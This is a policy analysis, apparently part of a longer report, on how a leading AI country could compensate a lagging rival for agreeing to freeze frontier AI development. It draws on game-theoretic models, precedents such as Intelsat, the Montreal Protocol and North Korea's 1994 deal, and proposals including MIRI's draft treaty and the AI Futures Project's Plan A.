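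Older models would be worth more to countries further behind. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, recommended that Washington offer partners useful AI applications so that those partners would want less frontier compute of their own. Price also matters more in these countries. In early 2025, moderate use of an Anthropic model by software developers cost about $18 a month. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access, so cheap models would do little for them.

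### Compute and know-how

Compute is one of the most valuable things a leader could share, and sharing it changes the balance quickly. If the United States has nine units to China's one and transfers one, the split becomes eight to two. The United States would have given up a ninth of its compute, and its advantage would have fallen from ninefold to fourfold.

The risk depends on where the chips are. A leader can meter cloud computing and switch it off, but it can't recall chips in a laggard's data centre. Researchers have proposed chips with built-in limits that would let a country run models but not train large new ones. Dennis and colleagues caution that such controls need much more research.

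Safety research is the easiest thing for a leader to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) recommends that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes share test results, evaluation tools and open research questions with their counterparts abroad, partly because their own staff are limited. The United States shared safety research with a rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic methods for preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions, though it later withheld more complex ones.

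A leader that fears accidents should want to share safety research even if it gets nothing back, so the laggard has little reason to give anything up in return. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and became one of the methods that made chatbots commercially useful.

### When sharing technology stops a race

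The technology for building models would be worth more to a laggard, and a leader would normally guard it most closely. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) nevertheless identifies conditions in which a leader gains by sharing some of it. In its model, two states build up units of AI knowledge. In each period a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Nobody knows in advance which discovery will be the breakthrough that ends the race.

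Under this bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, they go back to racing. While the bargain holds, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for it, and both face fewer accidents.

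In one example, research produces a discovery 40% of the time and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so the leader would need 25 periods on average. The harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning it. The bargain works only if the leader is exactly two units ahead, because with a one-unit lead the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking that it would rather race, and with a three-unit lead the leader is safe enough that it would rather not share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

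Lower stakes make this bargain harder to reach. If the harm from losing is no greater than the benefit from winning, the laggard would accept however far behind it is, but the leader never fears losing enough to make sharing worthwhile. The problem is easier when ordinary discoveries bring little immediate benefit, because a laggard that is far enough behind then drops out by itself.

Stafford and Trager then considered a leader that offers money instead of technology. While the laggard is paid to stop its research, it learns nothing new and the gap grows. Eventually it is too far behind to race effectively, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes research while it still can. The leader foresees that too, so in some cases they never make a deal. A single large payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.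 Cash works in the model when discoveries are rare enough that the gap grows slowly.

Offering laggards the use of the leader's models would probably fail in the same way as offering cash, because using a model doesn't teach them how to build one. Sharing the technology itself keeps a laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to honor its promise.

Under this bargain, however, the leader carries on towards the breakthrough, so it isn't a freeze. If both sides stopped, the leader could share only what it already knew. A leader three units ahead that shared one unit a year would have no lead and nothing left to share after three years. Sharing technology therefore suits a short freeze, or one meant to let the laggard catch up. Money should work better under a freeze than it does in the model, because the leader isn't pulling away. The laggard can still threaten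 to resume, provided it has kept its researchers and chips.

The evidence from nuclear technology is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that states given help with civilian nuclear power were more likely to seek weapons, but also evidence that the prospect of such help persuaded some states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### A vote in a joint project

A leader can give a laggard part of the project instead of paying it to stay out. The United States did this with communications satellites in the 1960s. It was far enough ahead to build a global system alone, and European governments concluded that they could not threaten to build a rival. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States shared the system anyway, largely because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries.

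Intelsat, the organisation that owned the satellites, began in 1964. Members invested capital and received a financial return, satellite service, and free access to the inventions and technical data. Votes depended on each country's expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those between the mainland United States and Hawaii, which increased the American share.

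| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | Just over 60%, and never less than 50.5% | At most 40%, whatever its use |
| Votes needed for major decisions | American votes plus 12.5% | Set by new governing bodies, one of them with one vote per country |
| Who ran the system | Comsat, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |
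| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

The United States needed some European support to reach the additional 12.5% required, because Australia, Canada and Japan had only 8.5% between them. But after 60 days without agreement, 8.5% was enough for decisions on matters such as budgets and launches, so the United States could go ahead with those three countries and without Europe.

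Other members accepted these terms partly because the agreement required a renegotiation, which began in 1969. The United States expected to lose votes in it, and gave up its majority on schedule. This is encouraging for anyone designing a freeze, but the members were mostly American allies, the American armed forces had their own satellites, and a smaller American share did not make anyone less safe. The Soviet Union stayed out and started its own system in 1971.

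Proposals for AI have borrowed the idea of shared ownership. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes dividing the benefits of a joint project fairly among member states. The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which follows Intelsat closely. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Countries and companies that joined later could buy another 23%, but companies would have no votes.

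The remaining 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models. They would also get cheap, restricted use of the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of the 10% would be split equally among countries and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would get about 1% of the project for stopping. By comparison, the laggard in the worked example wanted about 26% of the benefits.

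China could buy more shares, but the plan would still leave the United States with a majority. The plan might suit Brazil or Indonesia much better. It also aims to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, so it would not suit a country that wanted everyone to stop.

### Unrelated concessions

The leader can also offer concessions unrelated to AI, like the halt to Pacific fortifications that Japan received in 1922. For China, the obvious candidates are lower tariffs and changes in American policy on Taiwan. Justen adds promises not to conduct certain kinds of surveillance and assurances about how the United States would treat another country's leaders.

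The leader can be more generous with these concessions, since they don't narrow its lead in AI. But they tie the freeze to other disputes. If China had agreed to the freeze in exchange for American restraint over Taiwan, a crisis over Taiwan could restart the AI race. Taiwan would also bear much of the burden of a deal it had not agreed to.

### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful example of paying countries to give up a technology. The protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals an extra ten years to comply, but China and India still declined to join. They wanted cheap refrigeration and saw no reason to pay for a problem that rich countries had largely caused.

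In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals, which the treaty calls "agreed incremental costs". The fund had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China did in 1991 and India in 1992. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund, and if they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a majority in each group. Rich countries have since paid in more than $4 billion, and agreed on a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

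The treaty also made it easier to believe that the money would arrive. It says that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving the help. A country that doesn't get enough can notify the other parties, who can't begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the money worked because the treaty combined it with a threat. Members could not trade in the banned chemicals, or in some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. The threat was believable because the restrictions also helped members by keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. On their own, the restrictions could have forced poor countries to join on terms they thought unfair. The payments made joining worthwhile for these countries and the threat easier to accept.

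Generosity was easy because so much was at stake. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the American benefits of the treaty at about $3.6 trillion and the costs at $21 billion. Payment did not prevent all cheating. China received $150 million to stop producing CFCs, the main banned chemicals, but scientists later traced a rise in emissions of one CFC after 2012 largely to eastern China. They could do this because CFCs show up in air samples, a method that could not detect a secret training run.

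*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a similar combination for AI. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and large-scale cloud computing from countries that refused. Recipient countries could choose from subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running the models, training for their own experts, and cash. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

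The threat of exclusion would be weaker against China than it was over CFCs. China already faces export controls on chips, so it has less to lose by refusing, and American companies lose sales when the controls are strict. The incremental cost is also much harder to calculate than the cost of a new refrigerator factory, because a country that stops developing AI gives up a chance of leading the world in it.

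### Making the promise believable

Once a laggard has stopped, it is less able to object if the leader stops paying. In the worked example, the laggard needed 5 points to accept an 80% freeze. If it thinks the leader has only a one-in-four chance of paying, the leader has to promise 20 points.

Recent American policy gives countries that are behind reason for doubt. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule in January 2025 that sorted countries into three groups for access to AI chips, with almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took effect. Canada's sudden loss of access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was another example. Neither case broke a treaty, but both would alarm a country that had closed its own AI companies.

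Justen suggests paying in stages, with each side taking small steps it can reverse. China might halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States stopped paying. Governments tried something similar in 1994, when North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and the plant that could give it plutonium for bombs. In return, an American-led group would supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and build two reactors less suited to making weapons. North Korea would get the key nuclear parts only after inspectors had accounted for its past activities, and would dismantle its old reactors as the new ones were finished.

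The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late. The target for finishing the first reactor was 2003, but builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. That October the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The oil stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Exchanging concessions in stages limited what each side could lose, but also gave each repeated chances to accuse the other of delay.

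Putting valuable assets in the receiver's territory should give the leader more to lose by walking away. In Forethought's plan, half of the joint project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down. This approach is untested for AI. The North Korean reactors were meant to be such an asset, but an unfinished reactor is worth little to its host. A finished data centre would be valuable, and its host might seize it.

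Neutral custody has a better record. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. Algeria released the money once Iran had freed 52 American hostages, although the two governments did not trust each other. Much of it went to repay Iran's debts to banks. But in September 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue move from South Korea to Qatar, then agreed with Qatar a few weeks later to block it after Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel. Custody protects the receiver only if the leader can't pressure the custodian.

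Custody of AI models might work like the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel. Since 2019 the IAEA has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large reactor. A country in good standing can buy it if political disputes cut off its normal supply, so it has less need to enrich its own. A neutral body could similarly hold a copy of a frozen model and run it for a country whose access the leader had cut off. That body would be an obvious target for thieves. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights of its project's models and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed.

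Joint ownership worked in Intelsat, but it gives little protection if the asset is in another country and relations collapse. In the 1970s Iran lent money for Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, and bought the right to a tenth of its output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. France settled the dispute over the money in 1991.

All these remedies work only if breaking a promise would still hurt the leader. Justen warns that sufficiently advanced AI could let its owner ignore sanctions, lost assets and even the threat of war. A freeze helps by stopping the leader before it reaches that point, as long as the laggard can check that it has stopped.

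### Weapons, incentives and voters

A model that helps a country find and fix flaws in its own software can also find flaws in a rival's. The leader could limit sharing to systems that mainly help with defence, such as those that give early warning of disease outbreaks. The United States has set a precedent outside AI by giving other governments, including China's, data that help prevent collisions between satellites. But Dennis and colleagues note that removing every capability relevant to national security would be difficult and might leave little worth sharing.

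Payments can also reward the wrong behaviour. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader often shares only because the laggard is close enough to threaten it, so a country further behind would have reason to speed up. Carbon markets had a similar problem under the Kyoto Protocol, which let factories in China and India earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. Michael Wara, a legal scholar, estimated in 2007 that the credits were worth €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories appear to have adjusted their output to maximise their credits, and the EU stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

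A formula that ignores how threatening a country is would avoid this. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives a moral reason for one, arguing that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. Paying by population or need would fit that argument. But most of the countries with the strongest moral claim are not the ones whose consent a freeze needs. Forethought's 10% share treats people in China and Nigeria almost equally, which is fair to Nigeria but gives China little reason to stop. A leader might need one fund for everyone and a separate bargain with its closest rival. That bargain might need a cut-off date that has already passed, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

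Voters may refuse to pay for either. Only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Aid that buys the donor's own exports is easier to defend. The US export bank lends money to foreign buyers of American technology, but it approved less than $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023. A payment to China would be harder to defend than foreign aid or export loans. Lifting tariffs or chip controls would require no budgeted spending, though Americans who see the controls as protection against China would probably object more to lifting them than to a payment.

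## Rules that change who gains from a freeze

A leader can also compensate a laggard through the freeze's rules on what to count and where to set the limit. If those rules let the laggard keep building for a few years, the laggard gains something that no legislature has to fund and that the leader can't easily take back.

### Five rules for the same two countries

Suppose a leader has 90 units of compute and a laggard has 10, the nine-to-one ratio Parrack estimates for the United States and China. Suppose also that building a dangerous new system takes 20 units. The last column shows which country could build one if it broke the agreement.

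| Rule | Leader | Laggard | Gap | Ratio | Main objector | Who could run the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at present levels | 90 | 10 | 80 | 9:1 | Laggard | Leader |
| Both cut by half | 45 | 5 | 40 | 9:1 | Laggard | Leader |
| Equal ceiling of 30 | 30 | 10, rising to 30 | 20, falling to 0 | 3:1, falling to 1:1 | Leader | Leader, then both |
| Negotiated ratio | 50 | 30 | 20 | 5:3 | Both | Both |
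| Capability line at the leader's best model | 90 | 10 | 80 in compute, but none in models once the laggard catches up | 9:1 in compute | Leader | Leader, though both would have the best existing models |

Halving both sides' compute may leave the laggard worse off than a halt would, even though the leader gives up 45 units and the laggard only 5. The ratio between them stays the same, but the laggard may no longer have enough compute to compete. If it takes 8 units to train a competitive model, the laggard can do it with 10 units but not with 5. The cut also reduces the danger less than one might expect. If quadrupling compute doubles research speed, as Parrack's estimate implies, a leader with half its compute could still do research at 71% of its previous speed.

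The effect of an equal ceiling depends on whether the laggard can get the chips to reach it. If the United States accepted a ceiling of 30 but kept its export controls, China might stay near 10 for years. A laggard should therefore want the same agreement to include the right to buy chips.

The negotiated ratio of 50 to 30 matches the ratio of American to Japanese shares in the Washington Naval Treaty. It would leave the leader's research about 1.3 times as fast as the laggard's, compared with three times as fast under a halt. A capability line equalises the quality of the two countries' models, but the leader could still run about nine times as many copies.

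In the earlier bargaining example, both sides would accept a freeze that gave the leader between 41% and 74% of the benefits. If benefits followed compute, a halt and an equal cut would each give the leader 90%, far more than the laggard would accept. The negotiated ratio would give the leader 62.5%, which both would accept. Under the equal ceiling, the leader's share would start at 75%, just above the range, and fall to 50%, within it. But a laggard with a tenth of the compute may not have the 40% chance of winning assumed in the example. If it thinks its chance is below 20%, it should accept even the halt.

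The rules that a laggard is most likely to accept also tend to leave more countries with dangerous systems. Inspectors have to worry mainly about one country under the halt, but about two under the negotiated ratio. Gan calculates that deterring a laggard whose compute equals the leader's takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the much weaker laggard in the baseline case. The extra danger may still be worth accepting if the alternative is a race, because a halt that the laggard refuses to sign reduces no risk.

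### The same limit for every training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in November 2025, would apply the same limits to every country. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Developers could keep using models they had already trained, but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

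Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to complete the largest permitted training run. Huawei's Horinger site could do it in about seven hours, and Colossus 2 in half an hour. The limit is so low that American companies could no longer use their advantage in compute to train bigger models.

The United States would keep much of its technological lead under Scher and colleagues' plan, although they list giving up that lead among the plan's drawbacks. American companies could keep running every model they had trained before the agreement, however large, on about nine times as many chips as China has. A laggard could not repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, because it took about four times the permitted FLOP. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which might otherwise let a laggard catch up within the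 limit. In terms of the worked example, the plan combines a halt for finished models with an equal ceiling for new ones.

China would gain protection against the United States pulling further ahead. It would also get one of the two founding seats on the council that governs the agreement, despite having much less compute. The council could change the thresholds, and would probably have to, because the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 243 times as much today. The research restrictions are meant to slow this trend.

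The draft sets no restart date and envisages a halt that could last decades. Possible conditions for ending it include years of success in solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI. If AI development resumed through such a project, a country's position would depend mainly on its share of control over the project, and the draft does not specify how control would be divided.

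Scher and colleagues considered a version of the agreement that would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a country breaking the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips, mainly so that people could go on using existing AI. If the agreement collapsed, the leader, the United States, would therefore still have most of the chips and an advantage in a renewed race.

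### Plan A and a controlled catch-up

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the plan in July.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, describes a proposal to let development continue until 2035 in monitored data centres under a capability ceiling. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, and companies would have to publish their research. Alexander thinks China would agree partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

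The plan would change the distribution of compute as well. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the figures:

| | Before the deal | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

The American advantage over China would fall from 10:1 to 1.75:1, close to the negotiated ratio in the worked example. The United States would not have to scrap anything, because total compute would grow roughly 10,000-fold in the 2030s, with American compute increasing more than 4,000-fold and Chinese compute 25,000-fold. A government might welcome this if it cared only about its own gains, but refuse if it cared about the gap.

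Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan would attract China by offering open research and time to catch up, but that these same terms would make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that a deal both sides prefer would be hard to find at best, but adds that many agreements looked impossible for the same reason until governments signed them.

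China might also not think it needs the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a few months' lag in AI probably wouldn't persuade China to accept such invasive inspections, given its lead in electricity, batteries, robots and many other industries. One of the plan's authors replied that the country falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, it would become less interested in a deal and the United States more so. The critique also objects that the plan has no settled procedure for deciding what to ban. A majority of nations would decide, with votes "weighted by bargaining clout", so China's influence over the rules would presumably grow with its share of compute.

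### What happens if Plan A fails

Friedman reports that the plan gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Both governments would therefore have to give the terms of a collapse nearly as much weight as the terms of success.

The plan is meant to deter cheating by making each country's data centres vulnerable to the other. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them. Their chips would also stop working without regular messages from the rival. Each country could keep some compute in storage, in the same proportions as before the deal.

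If the United States cheated and China responded by destroying the data centres, the stored chips would restore the American advantage to about ten to one. Forethought notes that this gives China less reason to carry out its threat. If neither side destroyed anything, China would enter the new race with far more compute than it has now and full knowledge of American methods. The LessWrong critique raises the opposite concern, that China might trigger the destruction because its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. Which country would gain is hard to predict, since it depends on how much of each economy runs on AI by then.

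A collapse would also be more dangerous than the race the plan had prevented. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes AI improve itself about five times as fast. After a 10,000-fold increase in compute, self-improvement that would have taken a year might take less than a day. More countries could also start it, because compute and methods would have spread.

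Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop building data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. This would remove much of the danger from a sudden collapse. But it would hold the compute ratio near ten to one, so China would lose much of what makes Plan A attractive. The safer version may therefore need a larger side payment.

### Positions at restart

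A temporary freeze ends either in a joint project or in a new race. If it ends in a race, each country should care less about its share of AI during the pause than about its chance of winning afterwards.

In the earlier example, racing now carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and is worth 37 points to the leader and 23 to the laggard. Suppose a freeze gives researchers time to reduce that risk to 10%, after which the race resumes at the same cost of 5 points to each side. The table ignores whatever each side earns during the pause and how much it minds waiting:

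| Leader's chance of winning after the restart | Leader | Laggard | Who accepts the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62.5 | 17.5 | Leader only |
| 60%, as before | 49 | 31 | Both |
| 50% | 40 | 40 | Both |
| 45% | 35.5 | 44.5 | Laggard only |

If the pause leaves each side's odds of winning unchanged, both gain because the later race is safer. They don't need to agree on who deserves to win. The leader would accept even an equal restart, though by a margin of only 3 points. Both sides accept the pause as long as the leader's chance of winning at restart is between about 47% and 69%.

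A freeze that looks equal can still move the odds outside this range. If the leader keeps stockpiling chips during the pause, its chance of winning might rise to 75%, in which case the laggard should refuse from the start. If research is fully open and the laggard has a stronger industrial base, the leader might refuse for the same reason. Negotiators would therefore have to limit preparations for the next race as well as AI development.

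Economic growth could also change the odds. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years. Plan A therefore restricts the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

### Fixed terms and the right to leave

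*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on how a freeze should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a limit on training compute similar to MIRI's, with the United States about seven months ahead. Better data and methods would still improve AI under this limit. The leader would keep its existing models and chips, but a laggard that was good at using compute efficiently could narrow the gap.

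Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing the limit, which the parties would have to approve. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the freeze by two years or end it. The arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed mainly set out how a country can leave. None includes conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

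When the conditions are met, the limit would rise in steps for everyone at once, and each step would favour the leader more. Suppose the limit allows training runs of up to 5 units of compute. A leader with 90 units and a laggard with 10 can both do a run of that size. If the limit rises to 20, only the leader can use all of it. Plan A reduces this problem by letting the laggard build up its compute before the restart.

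The restart could instead depend on each country passing safety tests. The leader would probably pass first, since it has more money and chips for safety research, and could then restart while the laggard waited. If nobody could restart until everyone had passed, the slowest country would control the date, and a laggard still catching up might be in no hurry to pass. Sharing safety research would make either rule easier to accept.

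Finke points out that some conditions for ending a freeze can be manipulated. If the freeze continued until serious AI accidents stopped, someone who wanted it to last could cause an accident. If the restart required a joint project that included a particular country, that country could delay the restart by refusing to join.

Finke would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, mainly in case a country outside the agreement threatened to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. This notice period is short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice.

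Every country would have the same right to withdraw, but it would be worth more to the leader, which could restart with more chips. A laggard might ask for a longer notice period or for the leader to keep some chips under joint control until the period ended. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

### Ratios that change over time

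Negotiators could also agree on today's ratio as a starting point and a different one for later. In the worked example, the leader could give up 8 units a year while the laggard added 4:

| Year | Leader | Laggard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 9:1 |
| 1 | 82 | 14 | 5.9:1 |
| 2 | 74 | 18 | 4.1:1 |
| 3 | 66 | 22 | 3:1 |
| 4 | 58 | 26 | 2.2:1 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 1.7:1 |

Small steps limit how much either side has to trust the other. If the leader left after two years, the laggard would have 18 units instead of 10. But in the third year the laggard would pass the 20 units needed for a dangerous project, so inspectors would have to be ready by then. The leader might also be tempted to leave just before that point. The United States kept to a similar schedule in Intelsat, but with much less at stake.

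The main objection to reviews is that each one reopens the quarrel, as later naval conferences did with Japan's 60%. A known review date also gives each side a reason to build up beforehand, as an initial baseline does. Finke warns that developers who expected a freeze to expire would spend the last part of it preparing to speed up.

A schedule fixed in advance would avoid some of these disputes, but it would have to be set without knowing how quickly methods will improve. At the recent rate, even a sensible limit will soon be out of date. Governments could let a technical body adjust every country's limit by the same factor, and require the parties' consent to change the ratio between those limits. Even then, lower limits could hurt one country more than another, so the two kinds of decision would never be completely separate.

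The outcome of a review also depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose the freeze gives the leader 62.5% of benefits worth 90 points, or about 56 points. By the review, the leader expects a 75% chance of winning a safer race, and values racing at 62.5 points. If the freeze ends without a new agreement, the leader can demand about 69% of the benefits in return for staying. If the freeze continues until both sides agree to change it, the leader has to formally withdraw to threaten to race, and the laggard can use the notice period to prepare.
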